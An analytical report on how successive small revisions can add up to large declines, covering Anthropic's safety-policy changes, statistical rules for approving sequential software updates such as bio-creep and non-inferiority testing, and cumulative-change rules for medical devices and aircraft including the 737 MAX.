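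Anthropic has also paused releases when no promise required it to. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore be more cautious than its policy requires. But outsiders cannot rely on such a pause as they could on a binding rule, because the company can decide when its safeguards are good enough to end it.

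### Tests an outsider can apply

The easiest test is whether the company keeps a change log with the old wording, the new wording and a reason for each change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this well for the company's safety goals, preserving each former goal's original wording, target date and outcome. One goal, with a target of January 2027, was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company recorded it as completed in October 2026 before removing it from the current list, so a reader can check that the goal was met and not quietly abandoned.

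If a log lists changes one at a time, the reader still has to add them up. A table like the one above, with the first text beside the current one, would show the total change, and the company could update it with every version.

A reason for revising a policy is more convincing if the company publishes it before a model reaches the threshold, when the company doesn't yet know which wording will suit it. Anthropic's decision to stop defining the highest safety levels does fairly well on timing, because the company announced it before reaching those levels. The narrower list of insiders does badly, because it took effect in the month the rule began to apply. A late change can still be correct, and the company could show good faith by applying the old rule to models it has already trained and the new one only to later models.

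Re-scoring is more demanding. The company or an outside reviewer applies both the old and the new rule to the same models. Suppose three successive models score 50, 65 and 80 on some measure of danger, while the company raises its threshold from 60 to 75 and then to 90. Each model scores below the threshold in force at its release, but the second and third score above the original threshold of 60.

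METR's figures on AI research let us try this on a real rule. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives two of them. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold was a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is one way a reader could have understood the February text, Anthropic had passed it by a wide margin. Under the April wording, the result is too close to call.

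Neither figure is decisive. The productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. The growth rate depends on the baseline. AI may already have been speeding up research before October 2025, and if so, comparing with a period without that help could give a higher rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold.

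The May revision may have changed the verdict on novel weapons, but the published wording doesn't settle whether it did. A model that gives significant help might not have met the February definition, which required a more destructive weapon. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing its verdict under both definitions. The verdict matters because crossing the threshold commits the company to extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models and to giving policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

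The direction of the changes is also informative, because revisions driven by new evidence should sometimes make the company's work harder. Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave up the pledge to pause, the lower AI research threshold, and the fixed schedule for tests, but it added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, gave the Trust more power, and extended the weapons rule to somewhat less destructive weapons. A company whose every amendment made releases easier would deserve more suspicion, even if it had a good reason for each one.

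UA.News reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic is considering a further revision to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The company doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight. Since Anthropic has already declared the AI research threshold met, any such revision will come too late to pass the timing test. The late timing will matter less if the new text restricts what Anthropic may do than if it moves the threshold again.

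## What happens when many updates are approved in turn under different rules?

The result of a series of updates depends partly on which earlier version each update has to match. Statisticians have compared several rules for approving updates, mostly in simulations of medical software, where they can repeat the same series many times. If each update only has to match the last approved version, quality can decline steadily even when every test result is correct. Testing against the first version limits that loss but can allow later improvements to be lost. Testing against every approved version avoids both problems, but good updates take longer to be approved.

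### Non-inferiority tests and bio-creep

The simulations use a method from drug trials. Once a good treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be cheaper or easier to take, so they often want to show only that it isn't much worse. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse the new drug can be and still pass.

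Researchers start from the assumption that the new drug is too much worse and look for evidence against this. If $d$ is the new drug's cure rate minus the old one's, and $m$ is the margin, the assumption they try to reject is

$$d \le -m$$

Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and the new drug's cure rate in the trial is 2 points lower. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to +2, the drug passes. If it runs from −12 to +8, the drug fails, because the trial was too small to rule out a loss of more than 10 points. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses the same test to check whether a machine learning classifier is about as accurate on a customer's data as on its original test data.

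*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two criteria regulators use to set the margin. The new drug should keep some of the old one's effect, typically at least half, and the loss should be small enough to be clinically acceptable. The stricter criterion applies. If a placebo cures 60 percent of patients and the standard drug cures 80 percent, keeping half the effect allows a loss of 10 percentage points. If doctors would accept a loss of only 5 points, the margin is 5 points.

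Suppose companies develop a series of drugs, each 4 points worse than the one before, and test each against its predecessor. Every drug is within the margin, but the fifth cures 60 percent of patients, no more than the placebo. This is bio-creep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation.

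Flaws in a trial can speed up the decline. If 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, this can raise the chance of wrongly accepting a drug from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. *Through the looking glass* describes a related problem in trials that lack assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Such a trial will probably find no difference between the drugs, which counts as success in a non-inferiority trial but would count against the drug in a trial meant to show that it is better.

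One remedy is to keep returning to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, argues that margins should be based at least partly on the trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. This assumes that the older drug still works as well as it did in those trials, which *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) calls the constancy assumption. Researchers can also avoid a chain of comparisons. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* recommends finding out how short a course of treatment can be by testing all the lengths in one trial, instead of shortening the course a little in each new trial.

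### What counts as an acceptable update

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether bio-creep could also happen in software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was then considering whether to let manufacturers update medical software under a plan agreed in advance. The study assumes that a manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one, and that an automatic rule decides which changes to approve.

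One of its examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Its sensitivity, the share of real blockages it flags, was 87 percent. Its specificity, the share of clear scans it does not flag, was 89 percent. An update can raise one of these and lower the other, so a rule requiring improvement on both would block many useful changes.

Feng and colleagues therefore call an update from version $f$ to version $f'$ acceptable if

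$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every measure } k$$

and

$$m_k(f') > m_k(f) \quad \text{for at least one measure } k$$

Here $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the margin for that measure. The new version must be better on at least one measure and cannot be worse on any measure by more than that measure's margin. With a margin of 0.05, ContaCT could move to a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.92. It could not move to 0.81 and 0.95, because sensitivity would fall too far, or to 0.86 and 0.88, because neither measure would improve.

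A series of acceptable updates can still lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose both measures start at 0.80 and the margin is 0.05. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates with each update.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
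| Start | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | yes | no |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | yes | no |

Both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates, so after twenty updates they have each fallen by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. Larger tests wouldn't prevent this, because each update really is acceptable compared with the version before it.

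### The six rules

Feng and colleagues compared these rules:

- **Blind:** approve every update.
- **Fixed:** keep the first version and never update it.
- **Reset:** approve an update if a test at the 5 percent level shows that it is acceptable compared with the last approved version. This is a rolling baseline.
- **Baseline:** apply the same test, but always compare with the first version. This is a fixed baseline.
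- **BAC:** approve an update only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of mistakes.
- **BABR:** make the same comparisons as BAC, but allow more mistakes when the software is clearly improving.

BAC stands for bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, which covers both sudden drops and slow declines. In the simulations, the BAC rule keeps this count to at most 0.2 in a window of 15 time points.

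It does so with an error budget. Each proposed update uses up part of the 0.2, which becomes available again once the proposal drops out of the window. If the budget is spread evenly over 15 proposals, the chance of wrongly approving any one of them can be at most 0.013. An update must pass comparisons with the approved versions from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. More comparisons don't use more of the budget, because a bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is already within its share.

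With an unlimited window, BAC would approve almost nothing in the long run. Spent budget would never be restored, so 200 proposals would get 0.001 each, and later proposals would get ever smaller shares. Each update can wait only a limited time for approval, which limits the data available to judge it. Eventually there wouldn't be strong enough evidence to approve even a good update in time, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. A window of a single time point, however, puts little limit on how many mistakes accumulate over time.

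BABR, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, partly solves this by rewarding progress. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for getting worse. The rule limits

$$\frac{\text{expected bad approvals}}{1 + \text{expected new benchmarks}}$$

to 0.2 within the window, with a similar limit on mistaken benchmarks. Feng and colleagues chose to divide by benchmarks because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

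### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives the specificity and sensitivity of the software in use, averaged over the whole run.

| Rule | Gradual deterioration | Rising and falling quality | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 0.762 / 0.762 | 0.928 / 0.922 | 0.790 / 0.790 |
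| Fixed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0.688 / 0.574 | 0.682 / 0.682 |
| Reset | 0.763 / 0.761 | 0.790 / 0.791 | 0.879 / 0.840 | 0.770 / 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.781 / 0.781 | 0.765 / 0.766 | 0.884 / 0.845 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.783 / 0.784 | 0.786 / 0.787 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.753 / 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.784 / 0.784 | 0.786 / 0.787 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.757 / 0.757 |

The next table shows the average number of updates approved after the first version and, in brackets, the highest bad approval count at any time.

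| Rule | Gradual deterioration | Rising and falling quality | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 98.0 (15.00) | 38.0 (3.84) | 18.0 (0) |
| Fixed | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Reset | 8.9 (1.18) | 2.7 (0.02) | 3.5 (0.08) | 3.4 (0) |
| Baseline | 1.2 (0.06) | 42.4 (6.30) | 21.1 (0.10) | 16.2 (0) |
| BAC | 1.0 (0) | 1.9 (0) | 2.2 (0.02) | 3.0 (0) |
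| BABR | 0.9 (0) | 1.9 (0) | 2.5 (0.04) | 3.0 (0) |

The deterioration simulation uses the pattern worked through above, over 200 time points. Under Reset, the software declined steadily, with specificity falling from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715 by the end. Baseline, BAC and BABR approved about one update each and finished at around 0.78 on both measures. Feng and colleagues left Blind out because it would eventually lead to a useless program.

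Baseline did much worse in the simulation where quality rose and fell. Proposed versions improved for the first 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. The first version scored only 0.697 on both measures, so after the software had improved to about 0.80, a version that had lost most of that gain could still pass a comparison with the first one. Baseline approved 42 updates and finished at 0.749, while Reset finished at 0.801 and the two error-controlled rules at 0.799.

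Feng and colleagues call Baseline the worst rule here, although in their table Blind made more bad approvals and both Blind and Fixed had lower average scores. Reset had the highest average because its tests are less strict than BAC's and BABR's, so it approved good versions sooner. It also avoided the later declines because it rejects any version that is worse on both measures. In the first simulation, by contrast, the deteriorating updates always offered a small gain on one measure.

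In the third simulation, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. Blind did best, since most updates were improvements. The rules that tested updates caught up, because small gains that a test misses add up until a later version is clearly better. After 40 time points, every rule except Fixed had reached at least 0.95 on both measures.

The fourth simulation shows how caution can delay improvements. Each proposed version was 4 points better on both measures than the latest approved one, and there were only 20 time points. All the rules that allowed updates finished at about 0.80, but BAC took longer to get there and averaged 0.753, compared with 0.790 for Blind. In a hospital, that delay would mean more missed diagnoses. Baseline did slightly better than Reset, probably because a growing lead over the first version is easier to detect than a single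 4-point step.

In the last simulation, performance rose and fell in a regular cycle, and every proposed version was worse on average than the one in use. When all versions rose and fell together, BAC approved almost none of them. When their cycles were out of step, a worse version could look better for part of the cycle, and BAC approved 0.82 updates on average. In that case, average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for Fixed. BABR gave very similar results.

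Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR could control mistakes indefinitely only by giving up much of the benefit of good updates. For regulators who want both lasting control and fast approval, they suggested that experts might conduct a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. They left finding more efficient automatic rules to future work.

### When the population changes

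The 2019 rules assume that patients stay much the same over time. Feng (2020) dropped that assumption in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. Hospitals change how they treat patients, new groups of patients arrive, and doctors may behave differently once they start to trust or distrust the software. A version that was safe when approved can therefore become unsafe even if it isn't updated.

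Feng's method, learning to approve, starts with several approval strategies and gives more weight to those that work. The simplest is to make no prediction and refer the patient to a human expert, at a fixed cost $\delta$. Others approve every new version at once, run repeated tests, or assume that the population could shift at any moment. After each batch of data, the weight $w$ of strategy $j$ changes according to its recent loss $L$:

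$$w_{t,j} \propto w_{t-1,j}\,e^{-\lambda L_{t-1,j}}$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights change. It averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, if two strategies started with equal weights and had losses of 0.1 and 0.3 per batch, the first would have about 25 times the weight of the second after ten batches.

If the population changes gradually enough, this method keeps the average loss below $\delta + \epsilon$, whatever updates the developer proposes. The limit doesn't depend on the latest version, so a series of small losses can't shift it. But it can be loose, as in the simulations, where Feng set $\epsilon$ at 60 percent of $\delta$.

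In one of Feng's four simulations, the population shifted every time the repeated tests approved a new version, which made that version worse than referring patients to an expert. The repeated tests did badly there but well when the population was stable, while the strategy designed for constant shifts did the reverse. A version of the learning-to-approve method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations.

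Feng also tried the method on hospital records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. The results showed that never updating a model does not guarantee safety. When a model that predicted deaths was left unchanged, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Retraining it every quarter and approving every new version gave an average loss of 0.075. Learning to approve gave a loss of about 0.08 without relying on every new version being good. An unchanged model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews declined more steeply. It was trained on reviews from January 2008, and its error grew from 0.85 stars at first to 1.15 by the end.

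### How much a single approval proves

Developers often accept an update if it scores higher than the old model on validation data, which they hold back from training. But if they tried many versions and kept the highest scorer, part of its lead may be luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked such updates on fresh data in five collections of datasets. Between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates performed the same as the old model or worse. Among updates that had gained half a point or less, the share was 38 to 64 percent.

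BRIDGE is a procedure that chooses an update using one part of the data and tests it on another. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. In experiments, this cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7 percent. But the experiments used conventional prediction models and tested one update at a time rather than a long series.

Developers can also go wrong by treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05, and the standard error of the measurement is 0.10. A reviewer who releases the update unless the test clearly shows too large a loss will release it about 56 percent of the time. A reviewer who releases it only if the test clearly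 shows that the loss is acceptable (non-inferiority) will do so less than 0.1 percent of the time.

The difference grows when a reviewer checks many groups of users. In one simulation with 32 groups, an update harmed one group by slightly more than the margin. A rule that blocks updates only on proof of harm approved this one in 99.7 percent of trials, while the non-inferiority test approved it in 2.6 percent. But in the team's experiments on a public dataset of digits, there was never enough evidence to pass the stricter test, so the old model stayed in use every time. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that their method works for upgrades of large general-purpose models.

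Developers also want to reuse test data, because good data is expensive. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied how to do this when the developer learns only whether each update passed. Even these yes-or-no answers can help someone fit later versions to the test. Over ten updates there are 1,023 possible tests, because each test depends on the earlier answers. Dividing a 5 percent error budget equally among them would leave about 0.005 percent for each. The study's methods pass the budget of a successful test on to later ones and account for how similar the versions are, so they approve many more good updates than an equal split would. They work whether the reference is the original version or the last approved one.

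### Correct verdicts can still add up to a decline

Two studies from 2026 offer guarantees for an unlimited series of updates, but they protect against different things. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the fact that two classifiers can differ in accuracy only on cases where they disagree. If they disagree on fewer than 1 percent of cases, the new one can't be more than 1 percentage point less accurate, and nobody needs to check which answers were right. In tests on 785 pairs of models, this was enough to approve 56 percent of the harmless updates. For the rest, people had to check only a sample of the disagreements.

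To cover a whole series, Balachandran gives each successive update a smaller share of one error budget. The hundredth update might then need roughly three times as many checked answers as the first. This avoids alpha-death as long as the developer can keep collecting data until the evidence is strong enough. In the 2019 simulations, by contrast, developers had only a few time points to show that each update was acceptable.

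Balachandran says that the method rules out bio-creep, in the sense that with high probability none of its verdicts is ever false. But a verdict of "safe" means only that the new version is not worse than the previous one by more than the tolerance, so small losses can still add up. If the tolerance is 1 percentage point and each update loses 0.9, twenty updates can all be correctly judged safe and still lose 18 points in total.

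A fixed limit closes that gap. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies AI systems that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. Before each update, the developer tests the new version on simulated data where a positive answer would be wrong, and deploys it only if its error rate is reliably below a set limit. The chance of ever deploying a version above that limit stays below a value chosen at the start, however many updates follow. This works because the error is clearly defined and simulated data is easy to generate.

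### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Bio-creep, a gradual decline across successive approved updates, can affect a chatbot as easily as medical software. Comparing a new version with every approved one would reveal the decline. It would also have helped where Baseline failed, because the next version would have to match a safeguard that improved last year.

General-purpose developers release far fewer major versions than in the simulations. At five releases a year, a window of 15 releases would cover three years, and a company would have too few cases to learn how often its rule gives the wrong result. But having few earlier versions makes it easier to compare a new one with all of them, if the company keeps the old models working.

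Choosing what to measure is a harder problem. Doctors broadly agree that missed diagnoses and false alarms are bad, but a chatbot might need 40 separate tests for harmful advice, deception, weak refusals and so on. With that many tests, the requirement to be better on at least one measure is easy to meet by chance. If an otherwise worse update had an independent 10 percent chance of improving each score, it would improve at least one of the 40 about 98 percent of the time. Showing that nothing got too much worse becomes harder. An update with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each test would pass all 40 only 13 percent of the time. Many of these tests also depend on someone judging free text, which Balachandran's guarantees don't cover.

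Tests also saturate. If two models both score 99 percent on a safety test, the test may no longer detect differences between them, and a non-inferiority result is then as uninformative as one from a drug trial without assay sensitivity. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. Once a model passes nearly all the easy biology tests, as Anthropic's models now do, its successor can become much more dangerous without scoring much higher. The developer then needs harder tests, and has to run the old models on them too in order to compare the new model with earlier versions.

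None of these rules can guard against rare disasters. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

Finally, the value of a non-inferiority test depends on the evidence for its reference. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that comparing two experimental treatments with little evidence for either does little to advance knowledge. If an old drug has outperformed a placebo in trials, showing that a new drug is nearly as effective gives some evidence that the new one works too. An AI model that has been in use for six months has no comparable record on severe harms, so showing that its successor is nearly as safe doesn't establish how safe either one is.

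## How do medicine, aviation, nuclear power and AI law treat accumulated changes?

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants let companies make small changes without a full review, so each has had to decide when many small changes amount to a large one. American device and aircraft rules require companies or regulators to consider earlier changes along with the latest. The main American nuclear rule mostly doesn't, although separate guidance limits a plant's total risk. In all three industries the reference point can move, so a long series of modest changes can produce a design very different from any a regulator examined as a whole. The new AI laws contain some protection against this but leave much of the decision to developers.

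### Medical devices: counting from the last clearance

In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). To get FDA clearance, the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. It doesn't have to prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides this itself and must keep records that FDA inspectors can ask to see.

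FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), which covers non-software changes, tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the one described in its most recent clearance, even if they have modified it several times since. Once the cumulative effect of the changes reaches the threshold for a new 510(k), the manufacturer should submit one. If a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

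Suppose a pump's battery life matters to patients, and a loss of more than 10 percent would count as significant. Four successive changes each shorten it by 3 percent, so each new pump is almost the same as the version before it. But the third pump's battery life is 8.7 percent shorter than the cleared pump's, and the fourth's is 11.5 percent shorter, so the fourth change requires a new clearance. Anthropic's former fourfold rule similarly counted from the last fully assessed model.

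Improvements can also require clearance. A manufacturer that redesigns a part to remove a known danger will probably have to submit a new 510(k), and it can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. This stops companies from avoiding review by calling a change an improvement, but patients may wait longer for a useful repair.

A manufacturer must apply for clearance if its risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, even if the device passes all its routine tests. If it decides not to apply, an unexpected test result should make it reconsider.

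Each newly cleared version of a device becomes the baseline for judging later changes. When manufacturers apply for a new clearance, the FDA asks them to describe the other changes they have made since the last one, if the original application would have covered such details. They would list a reworded warning, for example, but usually not a new resistor on a circuit board. The baseline therefore moves only after the regulator has had a chance to see most of what changed.

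Companies have resisted counting changes more strictly because it can require more regulatory submissions. The FDA first tried to update its 1997 guidance in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), industry claimed that the new text would increase submissions exponentially, and Congress took the extraordinary step of withdrawing it in 2012. The FDA presented the 2017 guidance as a clarification that would not significantly change its policy.

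### Chains of predicates

The guidance limits how far a device can drift between clearances. It does less to limit drift from one clearance to the next, because each clearance compares a new device with an earlier one, its predicate. The FDA may have cleared that predicate because it resembled an even older device, and so on back to devices on sale before the law took effect in 1976.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) follows one such chain, tracing the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy did not need a clinical trial of the finished combination to sell the hip. It recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

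This history resembles the bio-creep simulations, except that a manufacturer can also combine features from several predicates, so no single predicate has to resemble the new device in every respect. The study shows that a device can be many comparisons away from direct clinical evidence. Because the researchers chose a hip that had failed, the study does not show how often such devices harm patients.

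### Approving a series of updates in advance

Repeated clearance is a more pressing issue for AI software because manufacturers may want to retrain it often. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new clearance each time.

For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer should compare the device with each change to the device with none, and consider the combined effect of all the changes. This check happens before the first update and guards against accumulation, but it depends on how well the manufacturer can predict the combined effect.

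If a company uses a device with such a plan as a predicate, the law also requires it to compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared, not one later changed under the plan. The maker of a device with a plan can make a series of updates without individual reviews, but only within limits the FDA has already considered. The usual test still applies to changes outside the plan.

### Aviation: which year's rules?

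An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets safety standards. Those standards usually become stricter over time. When a manufacturer modifies an old design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to decide whether the new version must meet current standards or may keep to older ones.

An earlier version of the rule, quoted in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let a manufacturer choose whether to comply with the standards recorded in the existing type certificate or those in force when it applied for the change. A company that kept modifying the same design could therefore avoid many newer standards.

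The FAA changed its certification procedures for modified products in 2000. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that fewer products had completely new designs and more had multiple changes to approved ones. A 2013 FAA document with the same title says the FAA revised the procedures because incremental changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

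The 2000 rule referred to the changed product as a whole. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects, to clarify the agency's original intent. A manufacturer that replaces an aircraft's seats doesn't have to certify the whole aircraft again. But this approach depends on correctly determining which other parts a change affects.

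The text in force in August 2026, available in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the change and the affected areas to meet the latest standards. The manufacturer can use older ones in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

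When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. A separate rule requires a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a substantially complete investigation. In principle, then, a manufacturer can't avoid review simply by dividing a large redesign into small steps.

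### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA approved the first model in March 2017. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft certified in 1967. Boeing and the FAA treated it as an amendment to the existing type certificate. It was certified to a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, plus a few later ones that Boeing chose to meet.

Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX tended to pitch up in some conditions.

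The FAA then set up an international inquiry with members from its staff, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond.

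Boeing presented each change and the areas it affected separately, showing that each met the relevant standard. The inquiry thought the rule was instead meant to treat a change as affecting the whole aircraft until there was evidence that it didn't. Most of the failure analyses also concerned individual changes and subsystems.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was the same as on the previous generation and MCAS didn't affect it, so it fell outside a review of "change and areas affected by the change". But the sensor did affect MCAS, and both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that reviews also cover areas that affect a change.

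MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it to control pitch at low speed. The system was relatively mild at first and became much more aggressive, but the safety assessments were not consistently updated. The FAA board that decided on training was not fully aware of MCAS because a draft pilots' manual no longer described it.

The choice of baseline does not explain all of this. A reviewer who compared the MAX with the 1967 model might still have missed the connection between an old sensor and new software. The FAA also delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing staff and, according to the inquiry, may have had too few specialists on the project. Congress had long encouraged such delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

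The certification system also had an excellent record. The inquiry's chairman pointed out that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Modified versions of older designs were common during that period. Changing a proven aircraft can be safer than designing a new one, because engineers already know many of its weaknesses.

The inquiry nevertheless found a gap in the rules on when a changed design needs a new type certificate. The guidance focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes to software or to the crew's role as substantial. It had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety improvements. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the changed product rule, and key words such as "substantial" had no clear definition.

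### What Congress changed, and what it left open

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 required the FAA to work with foreign regulators on revising the changed product rule, so that reviewers would consider changes in the context of the whole aircraft. Other sections dealt with weaknesses the MAX exposed. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

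Revising the rule itself has taken much longer. Broderick, in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, reported that the FAA hoped to finish by the end of 2025. The agency extended its advisory committee's work in April 2026, and in August the rule still contained the provisions described above. In the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the FAA again asks for guidance on evaluating changes from a whole-aircraft perspective.

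The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) found that regulators hadn't settled what to compare a new version with. The committee, made up largely of industry experts, called the existing policy on this comparison for substantial changes "silent, confusing, or conflicting".

An international group of regulators proposed that the FAA compare a new version of an aircraft with two reference points. It would use a baseline product to decide whether the change was significant, and a reference type design to decide whether the aircraft needed a new type certificate. The reference type design would stay the same until a later version had met all the current standards without exceptions.

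The committee also proposed measurable criteria. An airliner would need a new type certificate if the changes affected at least three of five characteristics:

- its main configuration or overall construction;
- its airframe, for instance if the fuselage became more than 40 percent longer or the exposed wing area grew by more than 30 percent;
- systems that perform critical functions, if accumulated changes extensively affected the overall architecture or how the crew operates the aircraft;
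- the principle by which its engines work;
- its thrust or maximum take-off weight, if either changed by more than 45 percent.

The reference makes a large difference to the 737. Boeing's published figures for the longest MAX then certified, the MAX 9, can be set beside those for the first 737 and the 737-900ER, a similar model from the previous generation:

| | First 737, 1967 | 737-900ER | 737 MAX 9 | Increase since 1967 | Increase since the 737-900ER |
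|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28.7 m | 42.1 m | 42.2 m | 47% | less than 1% |
| Maximum take-off weight | 49.9 t | 85.1 t | 88.3 t | 77% | 4% |

Compared with the 1967 aircraft, the MAX 9 exceeds the thresholds for both length and weight, using total length to approximate fuselage length. It would need to meet only one more criterion, and half a century of changes to its systems might well satisfy it. Compared with the 737-900ER, it exceeds neither threshold. Whether the proposed test requires a new certificate could therefore depend on which aircraft the MAX 9 is compared with.

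The FAA committee generally opposed a separate reference type design. It feared that manufacturers would avoid useful improvements that brought them closer to having to pay for a new certificate. A new certificate can also require an aircraft to meet stricter noise, emissions and fuel-efficiency rules, so a company might abandon a safety improvement for reasons unrelated to safety.

As a compromise, the committee suggested letting a manufacturer establish a new reference by voluntarily submitting a derivative aircraft to a complete investigation. Unlike the regulators, the committee would still allow exceptions to the latest standards where the aircraft achieved the standards' safety aims. This would encourage manufacturers to have more derivatives fully examined, but a reference with many exceptions would be a weaker starting point for the next series of changes.

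The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommends naming the reference type design as the comparison for substantial changes. The FAA would still count all earlier relevant changes to the baseline product when deciding whether a change is significant.

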